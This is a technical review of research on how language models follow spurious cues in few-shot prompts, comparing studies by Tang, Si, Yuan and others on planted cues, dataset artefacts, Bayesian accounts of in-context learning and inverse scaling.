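In Tang and colleagues' extraction test, the model has to copy a director's name out of a question. A demonstration might be "Which ##Steven Spielberg## film is about a shark?", with the answer "Steven Spielberg". The model could get this right by recognising the director or by copying whatever is between the "##" signs. A test question might be "Which Ridley Scott film stars ##Russell Crowe## as a gladiator?" The correct answer is Ridley Scott, but a model that copies the marked name will answer Russell Crowe.

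The drops were mostly smaller than with reviews. OPT-13B answered 81.7% of the ordinary film questions correctly and lost 7.9 points with a letter cue and 6.6 with a word cue. GPT2-large started at 76.9% and lost 11.9 points with the letter cue but 44.4 with the word cue. Tang and colleagues explain the test with "##" but report results only for "letter" and "word" cues. In a second extraction task, the model had to find the departure date in a travel request, and the cue in the test input surrounded a randomly chosen word. OPT-13B started at 76.0% on this task and lost 4.6 points with the letter cue and 2.9 with the word cue.

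Tang and colleagues suggest that the cue was weaker here because its position varied between questions. Another possible reason is that extraction has no fixed target label. In the review experiments, a general preference for "positive" could add to the drop, but in extraction the marked name changes with each question, so a model can't favour it in advance.

Tang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a model that wrote "##Ridley Scott##" would have been marked wrong despite finding the right person. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often the models gave the actor's name, which would be evidence that they used the shortcut.

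### Later tests of planted cues

The basic result also holds for other models. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, found that models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters usually followed a cue planted in correctly labelled demonstrations. Schoch and Ji found that models can also pick up length as a cue. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained specifically to classify from examples in their input were also susceptible to spurious features, though these were not general language models responding to prompts.

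Newer models can create a scoring problem. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama often answered all the demonstrations in turn before the test question. A program that read only the first line would have recorded the answer to the first demonstration instead of the test answer. The choice of scoring rule could decide whether a cue seemed to matter. For Llama and a planted square symbol, the score was 0.065 if such lists counted as no answer, and 0.539 if the researchers left out the lists that never reached the test question.

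A planted cue can also be a topic. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a concept-level correlation. For instance, the positive demonstrations might all mention food, such as burgers and salsa, while the negative ones are about an airport and a closed shop. The test input is a negative review that complains about a Thai steak. No demonstration contains the word "steak", so the model can follow the cue only if it treats steak as food.

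Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 prompts with eight demonstrations. In the biased prompts, the four demonstrations on the topic had one label and the other four had the opposite label. In the balanced prompts, both labels were equally common among demonstrations on the topic and among the others. The researchers repeated each test three times with different demonstrations and averaged the results.

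Their measure compares accuracy on texts with and without the topic, separately for each label. With two labels it is

Bias = [*A*₁(topic) − *A*₁(no topic)] − [*A*₀(topic) − *A*₀(no topic)],

where *A*₁ is accuracy on positive texts and *A*₀ is accuracy on negative ones. Suppose the topic raises accuracy on positive reviews by 2 points and lowers it on negative reviews by 4. The bias is then 2 − (−4) = 6 points, which means that the topic pushes the model towards "positive". Plain accuracy could miss this, because the gain on one label partly cancels the loss on the other.

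The effects were small. Zhou and colleagues tested twelve topics in four sets of reviews, and switching from balanced to biased prompts changed the measured bias by at most 3.6 points. In shoe reviews that mentioned style, the bias was already 11.6 points with balanced prompts and rose to only 12.6 with biased ones. Most of that bias must have already been in the model or come from something else in those reviews. Average accuracy on texts with the topic fell only from 76.8% to 76.4%.

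It's not certain how many of the changes went in the expected direction, because the paper's text and results table disagree. Zhou and colleagues write that the bias for "service" changed from positive to negative in Yelp reviews, where the demonstrations about service were negative. Their table shows that change in a different set of restaurant reviews, and lists that set as the one with the negative demonstrations. If the table is right, nine of the twelve topics moved as expected, and the average shift was 1.2 points. If the text is right about the demonstrations and the table is right about the numbers, only seven did, and the average shift was 0.5 points.

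Zhou and colleagues conclude that models do use concept shortcuts in prompts, though less than after fine-tuning on skewed data, and they suggest that a few examples can't form a strong link between a topic and a label. The results are too small and uneven to support more than a weak effect. They also don't show that topics are inherently weaker cues than fixed phrases. GPT-3.5 was more capable than GPT-2 or OPT, and its prompts included a written instruction and twice as many demonstrations as those in Tang and colleagues' main experiments. Any of these differences could have helped it stay on the intended task.

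### Cues that come from the dataset

Unlike planted cues, artefacts are regularities that enter a dataset by accident as people write or collect its texts. A model may learn them in training and rely on them in a new prompt, even if no demonstration contains them. A low score on inputs with an artefact is therefore not evidence that the model learned a shortcut from the demonstrations.

The few-shot experiments of Yuan and colleagues mostly concern artefacts, although researchers often cite them alongside those of Tang and colleagues. Their collection of tests, Shortcut Suite, mainly covers natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither. Tang and colleagues had avoided this task because models did poorly at it when given demonstrations.

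Yuan and colleagues tested whether words like "not" make models more likely to answer "contradiction". They added true statements such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. With three ordinary demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4's score fell from 83.9% to 49.7%, and the score of Google's Gemini-Pro fell from 77.9% to 45.6%. In another test they repeated phrases like "and red is red" five times in various positions, and GPT-4 scored 69.7%.

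The demonstrations were random examples from a standard dataset, so nobody had paired these additions with a label. The errors could come from an existing association between "not" and "contradiction", or from an irrelevant clause distracting the models. Yuan and colleagues looked at which wrong labels the models chose, but only for prompts without demonstrations.

Three further tests use pairs in which the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. One pair has the premise "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and the hypothesis "The student waited". The student may not have waited, so this is not entailment, but a model that relies on the repeated clause will label it as entailment. Half the pairs in each set are entailments. Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on these tests without demonstrations, with ordinary demonstrations, and with demonstrations from the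 same collection as the test set. The table gives its accuracy on two of the tests.

| Test pairs | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Demonstrations of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, entailment | 69.5% | 93.3% | 86.3% |
| Same words, not entailment | 83.8% | 38.7% | 90.3% |
| Repeated clause, entailment | 67.5% | 96.7% | 82.3% |
| Repeated clause, not entailment | 40.2% | 9.3% | 35.0% |

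With ordinary demonstrations, the model became much more likely to answer "entailment", going from about 64% of the time to 94% across the last row and the entailed pairs it is averaged with. Accuracy in the last row therefore fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, but accuracy on the entailed pairs rose almost as much. The average of the two rows only went from 53.9% to 53.0%, so the model was about as bad at telling the pairs apart as before. On the pairs with the same words, the model did get worse, and the average fell from 76.7% to 66.0%.

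With ordinary demonstrations, the model ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on entailed pairs and 0% on the others in all three tests. It may have been repeating one answer regardless of the input, since it scored only 35.6% on the standard dataset, where guessing among three labels gives 33.3%. The largest Llama 2 model had nearly the same scores on the repeated-word tests but got 57.8% on the standard dataset. It can't have been answering "entailment" to everything there, so the repeated words are a more plausible cause of its errors on the repeated-word tests.

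In Yuan and colleagues' figures, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with demonstrations of the same kind as the test pairs than with no demonstrations in seven of nine comparisons, although they conclude that it did worse. The comparisons cover six types of shortcut, three of which have separate scores for entailment and non-entailment. The two exceptions were the non-entailed halves of two repeated-word tests. The demonstrations probably helped because they can include non-entailed pairs that repeat the premise's words, and such pairs are evidence against the shortcut. By contrast, Weber and colleagues had found that changing the demonstrations barely affected accuracy on inputs designed to lack the usual regularities.

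The terminology can obscure the difference between planted cues and artefacts. Song and colleagues list negation words and word overlap as acquired shortcuts, but in most of these experiments the demonstrations had not taught the pattern, so "instinctive" would fit better. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses "demonstration shortcut" to mean a model's reliance on what it already associates with the words in the demonstrations, rather than on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. This is nearly the opposite of following a planted cue, where the model relies on a pairing in the prompt that it should have ignored.

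Labels can also mislead a model when the texts contain no cue. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", then asked them to classify descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had equal numbers of both labels. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were. Arguably, the prompt had shown a task whose answer is always "cat". In any case, a planted-cue test needs both labels among its demonstrations, or the model may repeat the only label it has seen, whatever the cue.

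## When the cue competes with the meaning of the text

In May 2023, Tang and colleagues called language models "lazy learners". The same month, Si and colleagues reported that GPT-3 sorted reviews by sentiment and largely ignored punctuation, length and single words, even though these features predicted the labels in its prompts just as well as sentiment did. The experiments differed in several ways that affect how strongly a model follows a cue, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

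### What GPT-3 followed

In each of Si and colleagues' prompts, two features matched the labels of all sixteen demonstrations but predicted different labels for the test inputs. When the labels were bare digits and there was no instruction, nothing else in the prompt favoured either feature. The results are averages over three random sets of demonstrations.

Of the two GPT-3 models, davinci was a base model trained only to continue text, while text-davinci-002 had also been instruction-tuned. Their pretraining data differed too, so tuning may not explain every difference between them.

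The standard tasks were to sort film and restaurant reviews by sentiment, judge whether one sentence entails another, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and spot toxic comments. The table shows how often each model followed the standard task when the competing feature pointed to the other label.

| Standard task | Competing feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
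| Sentiment | Final exclamation mark or full stop | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | The word "food" or "nice" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant review | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment | Source, such as government text or fiction | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment | Relative length of the sentences | 47.7% | 72.7% |
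| Entailment | Negation words | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Yes-or-no answer | Average of four features | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Toxicity | Average of all features | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Both models clearly preferred sentiment to surface features, but the base model was almost evenly split between sentiment and the subject of the review. Subject is also part of a text's meaning, so the base model may have preferred meaning over form more strongly than it preferred sentiment in particular.

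Si and colleagues conclude that, on tasks with sentence pairs or passages, the base model tended to prefer shallow features such as word overlap, but the entailment results are more mixed. The model departed furthest from the standard task when the competing feature was the source of the text, which involves subject matter and style and isn't especially shallow. It followed word overlap, length and negation only about 55% of the time on average.

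The base model may also have been unable to do the task. In a further test, Si and colleagues replaced half the demonstrations with pairs on which entailment and the competing feature disagreed, and labelled those pairs by entailment. The base model still followed entailment on 53.2% of the test inputs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the instruction-tuned model reached 77.5%. The base model probably could not learn entailment from sixteen examples, in which case the shallow features had little competition. With the same change on the toxicity task, the two models reached only 51.1% and 57.5%, so their apparent lack of preference there may also reflect difficulty with the task.

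### How easily the preference changed

Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering the models towards one feature or the other. In some prompts they used label words that named a feature, such as "short" and "long", and in others they added an instruction. They also tried putting a stock explanation before each label, such as a statement that the review ends with an exclamation mark, and the model imitated it for the test input. The fourth method replaced half the demonstrations with disambiguating ones, which fit only the chosen feature. The table gives the average share of test inputs on which each model followed the chosen feature. The columns for the standard task leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.

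| Change to the prompt | Base, towards standard task | Tuned, towards standard task | Base, towards competing feature | Tuned, towards competing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting level) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

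Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, which had not been trained to follow them. For the instruction-tuned model, describing the competing feature worked better on average than giving demonstrations that ruled out the standard task.

The averages combine very different results for different features. The instruction-tuned model initially sorted reviews by film or restaurant only 7.6% of the time. An instruction raised this to 98.9%, and disambiguating demonstrations to 99.3%. Punctuation was much harder to teach. The model followed it on 3.4% of reviews with label words, about 15% with an instruction and 49.5% with explanations. With disambiguating demonstrations it did so on only 2.0%, even though eight of the sixteen labels in the prompt now contradicted the sentiment of the review. The base model followed punctuation more often with these demonstrations, on 26.9% of reviews.

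Word overlap was also hard to override. Label words and instructions slightly lowered the instruction-tuned model's agreement with it. Explanations about overlap reduced the base model's agreement from 69.5% to 50.0%, but a model that gives every input the same label would also score 50.0%, so the explanations may have stopped the base model from classifying the pairs. Si and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recognising overlap.

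### Why the two findings differ

The two studies' findings differ less than the phrase "lazy learners" suggests, because sentiment prevailed more often than not in both. The largest OPT model that Tang and colleagues tested followed sentiment on 62% of conflict inputs from the film-review set SST-2 when the planted cue was a sentence, and on 75% when it was a word. But GPT-3 followed sentiment over surface features at least 92% of the time, and that difference needs explaining.

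Some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from how they were measured. A general lean towards the target label could inflate the drops Tang and colleagues report, but not the balanced scores Si and colleagues use.

The label words can't be the reason, because Tang and colleagues used "positive" and "negative", which name sentiments and should have had the opposite effect. Si and colleagues isolated the effect of label words in their steering tests and found that meaningful labels usually strengthen the feature they name.

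**Model size and tuning.** The base version of GPT-3 resisted surface features in reviews, so instruction tuning is not needed for this. Size is a more plausible reason, because the base model had 175 billion parameters and the largest OPT model in the comparison had only 13 billion. However, that largest model also had the largest drops on SST-2 of the OPT models. Zhao, Jia and colleagues later found that models with up to 180 billion parameters usually followed planted cues, so size alone does not seem to protect a model. The effect of tuning may also depend on size. In Tamkin and colleagues' tests, training on human feedback made a mid-sized GPT-3 model worse at working out which of two features determined the label, but made the largest one much better. None of these studies ran both 2023 designs on the same set of models.

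Tang and colleagues added the same string to every marked text, whereas Si and colleagues chose texts that already had the feature. Natural features can still mislead a model. Schoch and Ji found that models used length as a cue even when the two classes differed by only about three tokens on average. Their entailment dataset was designed to be difficult, so the intended rule may have competed only weakly with length. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that models adopt topic cues from prompts, though the shifts they measured in GPT-3.5 were small.

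In Si and colleagues' study, the final punctuation mark is the cue most like an inserted one. It is a fixed character in a fixed place, like the symbols that Tang and colleagues added to the ends of reviews. Those symbols lowered accuracy in GPT-2 and OPT, but GPT-3 almost never followed the punctuation. A repeated sentence may be a stronger cue because it contains more tokens. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) used series of sentences that were random except for a few constant tokens. The model became more likely to produce these tokens with more repetitions, and the effect was stronger with four constant tokens than with two.

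Inserted phrases can also be weak cues. In another test, Yan and colleagues put a phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice." before the answer in each multiple-choice demonstration whose answer was D, then added it to the test questions. With one demonstration, accuracy on questions whose correct answer was not D was 61.2%, compared with 63.7% when the phrase appeared nowhere. With five demonstrations, accuracy was 63.5% with the phrase and 64.4% without it.

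Tang and colleagues varied only the cue's position and found the largest drops when it came at the end of the text. Position can't explain GPT-3's behaviour, because the punctuation mark also came last, just before the word "Label:". Yan and colleagues tested the effect of distance alone, using random sentences. After several repetitions, one constant token raised the probability of the next from near 0 to about 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other tokens came between them. The number of tokens in between hardly mattered. In both 2023 studies, a template word separated the text from the label, so neither had a cue directly next to the label.

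Tang and colleagues marked only the texts with the target label, while every review in the punctuation test ended in one of two punctuation marks. But the words "food" and "nice" also appeared with only one label, and GPT-3 still followed sentiment more than 95% of the time, so marking one label is not enough to make a cue effective. These words could occur anywhere in a review, though, so none of the reported features combined a single marked label with a fixed position and a repeated phrase.

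Tang and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main tests, while Si and colleagues used sixteen. When Tang and colleagues increased the number from two to eight, the drops generally became smaller. If that trend continues beyond eight, it would explain some of the difference.

Experiments have isolated the effects of position, label words and the number of demonstrations, but only within individual studies' designs. A weaker model, a more conspicuous cue and fewer demonstrations together most likely explain the difference. A direct test would add "This is a shortcut." to the demonstrations with one label in Si and colleagues' prompts and give these prompts to the same GPT-3 models. If the models still followed sentiment, the cue's form would be an unlikely explanation.

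### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Si and colleagues measured preferences between rules but did not establish where those preferences came from. One account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which weighs each hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand (the prior) and how well it fits the evidence (the likelihood).

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the documents that a model learns to predict. Each document follows some underlying pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that can infer the concept will predict the next words better, and it can do the same with a prompt whose demonstrations share one. Its prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

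*p*(output | prompt) = ∫ *p*(output | concept, prompt) *p*(concept | prompt) *d*(concept).

By Bayes' rule, the weight *p*(concept | prompt) is proportional to *p*(prompt | concept) × *p*(concept). The prior, *p*(concept), depends on how common the concept was in the training text.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such a predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of demonstrations grows. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the language model must match that distribution exactly. The demonstrations must also distinguish the right concept from every other concept clearly enough to outweigh the mismatch between the training text and a prompt that strings together unrelated examples. This last condition fails if two rules differ only in how they assign labels and agree on every demonstration.

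For a cue rule and a sentiment rule, and counting only the labels as evidence, the account reduces to

odds for the cue rule = prior odds × ∏ᵢ [*p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, cue rule) / *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, sentiment rule)].

If both rules assign the same probability to each demonstration's label, each factor is 1 and the choice between them depends only on the prior, however many demonstrations there are. This could explain why GPT-3 favored sentiment over punctuation, since people often sort reviews by opinion and rarely by their last character. But the explanation is circular unless someone measures the prior independently of the preference.

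One rule may fit the demonstrations better than the other even when both always point to the correct label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cue rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, while the sentiment rule gives it 0.85 because some reviews are ambiguous. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds for the cue rule by 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16. Four demonstrations multiply them by about 1.8, and sixteen by about 11. If the prior odds were 50 to 1 against the cue rule, its probability would be about 3.5% after four demonstrations and 19% after sixteen, and it would become the more probable rule at the twenty-sixth. A strong prior for the sentiment rule can therefore outweigh the cue rule's better fit when the prompt is short.

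The texts also provide evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues showed that longer examples reduce error in their setting, because both the inputs and the labels carry information about the concept. In a prompt with a planted cue, opinionated language could make a sentiment task seem more likely, while repeating an odd sentence could suggest that it matters.

### How well the account fits

Newer experiments support the general idea that models combine priors with accumulating evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a formula with a separate term for task priors to GPT-2 models, and it was as accurate as existing formulas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations of how a particular personality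 would answer questions. In their model, the log odds that it adopts the personality are

*b* + γ*N*^(1−α),

where *b* is the log prior odds, *N* is the number of demonstrations, γ is the strength of the evidence and α reduces the contribution of later demonstrations. Together with a term for changes made directly to the model's internal activity, this formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. The demonstrations always favoured the personality over its absence, however, so the experiment did not test two rules that fit equally well. In that case the evidence term would disappear and only *b* would remain.

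*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) comes closer to testing this prediction. It compares demonstrations that fit several rules with demonstrations that more clearly identify one, using the same test inputs. In models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, the clearer demonstrations gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a theoretical paper, splits a model's error into how far it falls short of an ideal Bayesian learner and the uncertainty about the task that even an ideal learner would have. Demonstrations that fit two rules leave much of that uncertainty unresolved.

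It is less clear which rules the prior favours. According to *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), models learn number concepts more easily when those concepts have short logical descriptions. "Ends with an exclamation mark" seems simpler to describe than "expresses a favourable opinion", yet GPT-3 followed the second rule. Familiarity with a task may matter more than simplicity when the two conflict.

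The simple version of the account predicts that each added demonstration strengthens the cue rule, as in the illustration, but Tang and colleagues found smaller drops as the number of demonstrations increased. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula doesn't explain this result, because it slows the growth of the evidence without reversing it. Schoch and Ji did find the expected pattern with text length, which began to affect answers at around eight demonstrations and typically had a stronger effect with more. Larger length differences can't explain the increase, because the average difference between the classes shrank as they added demonstrations.

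The two trends could be compatible if the models learned different kinds of cue rule. Tang and colleagues marked only one label. Suppose the model's cue rule predicts "positive" when the cue is present and gives each label a probability of 0.5 when it is absent. With the same invented numbers, one marked and one unmarked demonstration together multiply the odds for the cue rule by (0.99/0.85) × (0.5/0.85), or about 0.69. Four such pairs cut the odds to about a fifth of their starting value, so more demonstrations weaken the cue. In Schoch and Ji's prompts, every text was either long or short, and each one supported the length rule. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies also used different models and tasks.

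The account has more trouble explaining why GPT-3 resists disambiguating evidence. Under the illustrative numbers, each demonstration whose label follows punctuation and contradicts sentiment multiplies the odds for the punctuation rule by 0.99/0.15, or 6.6, so eight multiply them by more than three million. Yet in Si and colleagues' experiment, eight such demonstrations raised the instruction-tuned model's use of punctuation only from 0.9% to 2.0%. The model may have an extremely strong prior against the punctuation rule, or it may barely register the punctuation. Si and colleagues suggest another possibility, that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task, with less attention to how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels.

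Tamkin and colleagues compared models with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guessed until the demonstrations ruled out all but one of the possible features and then made no mistakes. With up to twenty demonstrations, every model they tested was considerably less accurate than this learner, and so were the human participants.

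## Do larger models rely on planted cues more?

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely on planted cues more. They reported that the accuracy drop grew with the number of parameters, both in classifying reviews and in extracting names and dates from questions. Song and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey and extend it to instinctive shortcuts. But the 2023 tables give the claim only limited support, and on related tasks the trend reversed once models became large enough.

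### The 2023 results by size

The case that larger GPT-2 models rely on planted cues more depends heavily on the one-word cue. Averaged over three datasets, this cue lowered accuracy by 1.0 point in GPT2-base and by 33.7 points in GPT2-large. But GPT2-base was already guessing on the ordinary tests, so its small drops don't show that it resisted the cue.

A model at that level can't do the intended task, so a test can't measure whether it would follow the task over the cue. The test can still detect that the model follows the cue if the model gives the target label to most conflict inputs and has no general bias toward that label.

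The four OPT models are a better test because they all scored at least 80% on ordinary film and product reviews. The table shows three of their results, with drops in percentage points and the remaining accuracy on the conflict test set.

| OPT model | SST-2, word: drop | SST-2, word: remaining | CR, sentence: drop | CR, sentence: remaining | Film questions, word: drop | Film questions, word: remaining |
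|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 5.8 | 84.3% | 49.8 | 40.3% | 15.6 | 67.3% |
| 2.7B | 0.8 | 85.3% | 58.6 | 30.7% | 13.9 | 67.7% |
| 6.7B | 8.5 | 85.0% | 49.2 | 39.8% | 6.8 | 73.9% |
| 13B | 20.6 | 75.4% | 34.6 | 57.7% | 6.6 | 75.1% |

The SST-2 film reviews best fit the claim that larger models rely on planted cues more, but even there the three smaller models scored within a point of one another, and only the 13B model did clearly worse. The paper's opening chart shows SST-2 drops for only the three largest OPT models. With the word cue, those drops grow steadily with model size, but the smallest model, which the chart omits, had a larger drop than the 2.7B model.

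With the sentence cue on the product reviews in CR, the largest model had the smallest drop. It was also the only one that still got more than half of the conflict inputs right.

The extraction results for OPT contradict the paper's summary. On the film questions, the drop in accuracy with the word cue shrank from 15.6 to 6.6 points as the models grew, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 81% and 83%. In all four combinations of extraction task and cue, the 13B model lost less accuracy than the 1.3B model.

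GPT2-large did lose more accuracy than GPT2-base in three of those four combinations, but GPT2-base had less accuracy to lose. With the letter cue on film questions, GPT2-base lost 6.8 points and GPT2-large lost 11.9, about 15% of each model's ordinary accuracy. The exception is the word cue on film questions, where GPT2-large lost 44.4 points. That figure is very different from the others and matches GPT2-base's ordinary accuracy on the same task, so it could be a copying error.

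Averaging the four classification datasets gives a clearer picture of the OPT models:

| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with word | Remaining with word | Drop with sentence | Remaining with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 75.3% | 29.6 | 54.5% |
| 2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 77.3% | 30.9 | 51.9% |
| 6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 77.4% | 29.5 | 57.3% |
| 13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 71.1% | 32.9 | 57.1% |

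The sentence cue had nearly the same effect at every size. The word cue had a much larger effect on the 13B model than on the others, which accounts for most of the apparent trend in classification. On the film reviews in MR, however, the 1.3B model lost slightly more than the 13B model. The tables give no margins of error, and with one model at each size, a single unusual model can look like a trend.

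### Why the drop and the remaining accuracy can disagree

The accuracy drop depends on how well a model does without the cue. Suppose a model would get a share *a* of the conflict inputs right without the cue, and the cue takes over on a share *q* of them, whether or not the model would have been right. Then

remaining accuracy = *a*(1 − *q*), and drop = *aq*.

If a planted cue determines the answer 30% of the time in two models, a model with an ordinary accuracy of 60% drops by 18 points to 42%, while one with an ordinary accuracy of 95% drops by 28.5 points to 66.5%. The more accurate model has the larger drop but still the higher remaining accuracy, although the cue influences both equally.

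Dividing the drop by the ordinary accuracy gives a rough estimate of *q*. For the averages above, the sentence cue took over on 35%, 37%, 34% and 37% of inputs, from the smallest OPT model to the largest. The word cue took over on 10%, 7%, 11% and 21%. The 13B model's higher ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain its greater sensitivity to the word cue. These estimates assume that ordinary accuracy is the same for both labels, which Tang and colleagues' figures don't show.

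Remaining accuracy is the more useful measure for a user deciding which model to trust with a careless prompt. For a researcher studying how much the cue changed a model's behaviour, the drop in accuracy is more useful, and the share of answers that switched to the cue is better still.

The same problem affects Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models use shortcuts more when a prompt contains no written reasoning. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on sentence pairs to which they had added irrelevant negations. With three ordinary demonstrations, the 7B, 13B and 70B models scored 3.2, 8.8 and 12.6 points lower on these pairs than on ordinary ones. But the 7B model scored only 40.2% on ordinary pairs, where guessing gives 33.3%. On the altered pairs, the three models scored 37.0%, 50.3% and 45.2%, so the smallest model still scored lowest.

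Their tests with repeated words are stronger evidence. When the hypothesis reused the premise's words but didn't follow from it, accuracy fell from 75.3% in the 7B Llama 2 model to 48.5% in the 13B and 3.6% in the 70B. GPT-4 scored 99.3% on the same test, so the trend within Llama 2 did not extend to a more capable model from another family. Without demonstrations, the three Llama models all scored between 40% and 43%. When the demonstrations included written reasoning, accuracy instead rose with model size, from 34.9% to 51.1% to 66.2%. These results concern artefacts rather than planted cues.

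In Liu's test with identical labels, Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters scored 0% and 1%, compared with 53% and 70% when the labels were mixed. The gap grew from 53 to 69 points only because the larger model was better at the task with mixed labels.

### Two misleading tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the contest's 99 entries and eleven winners. It compares models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which tracks performance more closely than parameter count. Two of the winning tasks use demonstrations that are correct but can still mislead a model.

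In the Hindsight Neglect task, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. In one demonstration, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses, and the answer is that he made the wrong decision. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of earning $250. He plays and wins, and the answer is that he made the right decision.

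The intended rule uses expected value, found by multiplying each result by its probability and adding the products. For Michael's bet this is

0.09 × $5 − 0.91 × $900 = −$818.55,

and for David's it is $173.50. In all ten demonstrations, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could also answer by checking whether the person won. The last question separates the two rules. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he happens to win. The expected value is −$46.70, so the bet was a bad decision, but the outcome rule says otherwise.

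Small models answered at about the level of chance. Many larger models did worse than chance, starting at about 10²² training operations, roughly the compute used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The decline was strong in the models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The task wasn't hard for people, since human workers agreed with the intended answers on every example McKenzie and colleagues checked.

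The outcome of a bet is a less arbitrary cue than a sentence about Mill Street, because people often judge decisions by their results. A model might have learned that habit from ordinary text. Below-chance accuracy shows that the model tends to follow the outcome rule, but not how much of that tendency comes from the demonstrations. An experimenter could test this by breaking the match between outcomes and expected values in half of the demonstrations.

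**Repetitive Algebra** is an even less direct test. The prompt contains nine solved equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35. The model must then choose 39 or 35 as the answer to a final equation, and 39 is correct. It can get this right by solving the equation or by copying the most common answer, and it gets it wrong by copying the most recent one. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model did the algebra, while low accuracy suggests a bias towards recent answers more than reliance on a cue in the text.

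Results differed by model family. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse as they got larger. OPT and a fine-tuned GPT-3 series mostly either improved throughout or got worse before improving. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the families may have differed in mathematical ability or in how strongly their training text rewarded copying recent material.

### When the trend reversed

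Wei, Kim and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's eleven tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original comparison. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose again as PaLM grew, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Accuracy still fell on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

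| Accuracy of PaLM | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Hindsight Neglect, one full solved problem added | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| Hindsight Neglect, solved problem with reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

An earlier version of the paper gave a different score for the 62B model on Hindsight Neglect, because Wei had accidentally swapped it with the score from another task.

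The 1B and 62B models had similar scores on Hindsight Neglect, but they may have reached them in different ways. Let *t* be the share of questions on which a model uses expected value and *d* the share on which it uses the outcome, and suppose it guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = *t* + (1 − *t* − *d*)/2 = 1/2 + (*t* − *d*)/2.

Accuracy depends only on the difference between *t* and *d*, so a model that always guesses scores 50%, and so does one that uses each rule half the time. The third row of the table suggests that the two models did differ. After seeing one problem solved with written reasoning, the 62B model scored 90.8%, while the 1B model stayed near chance.

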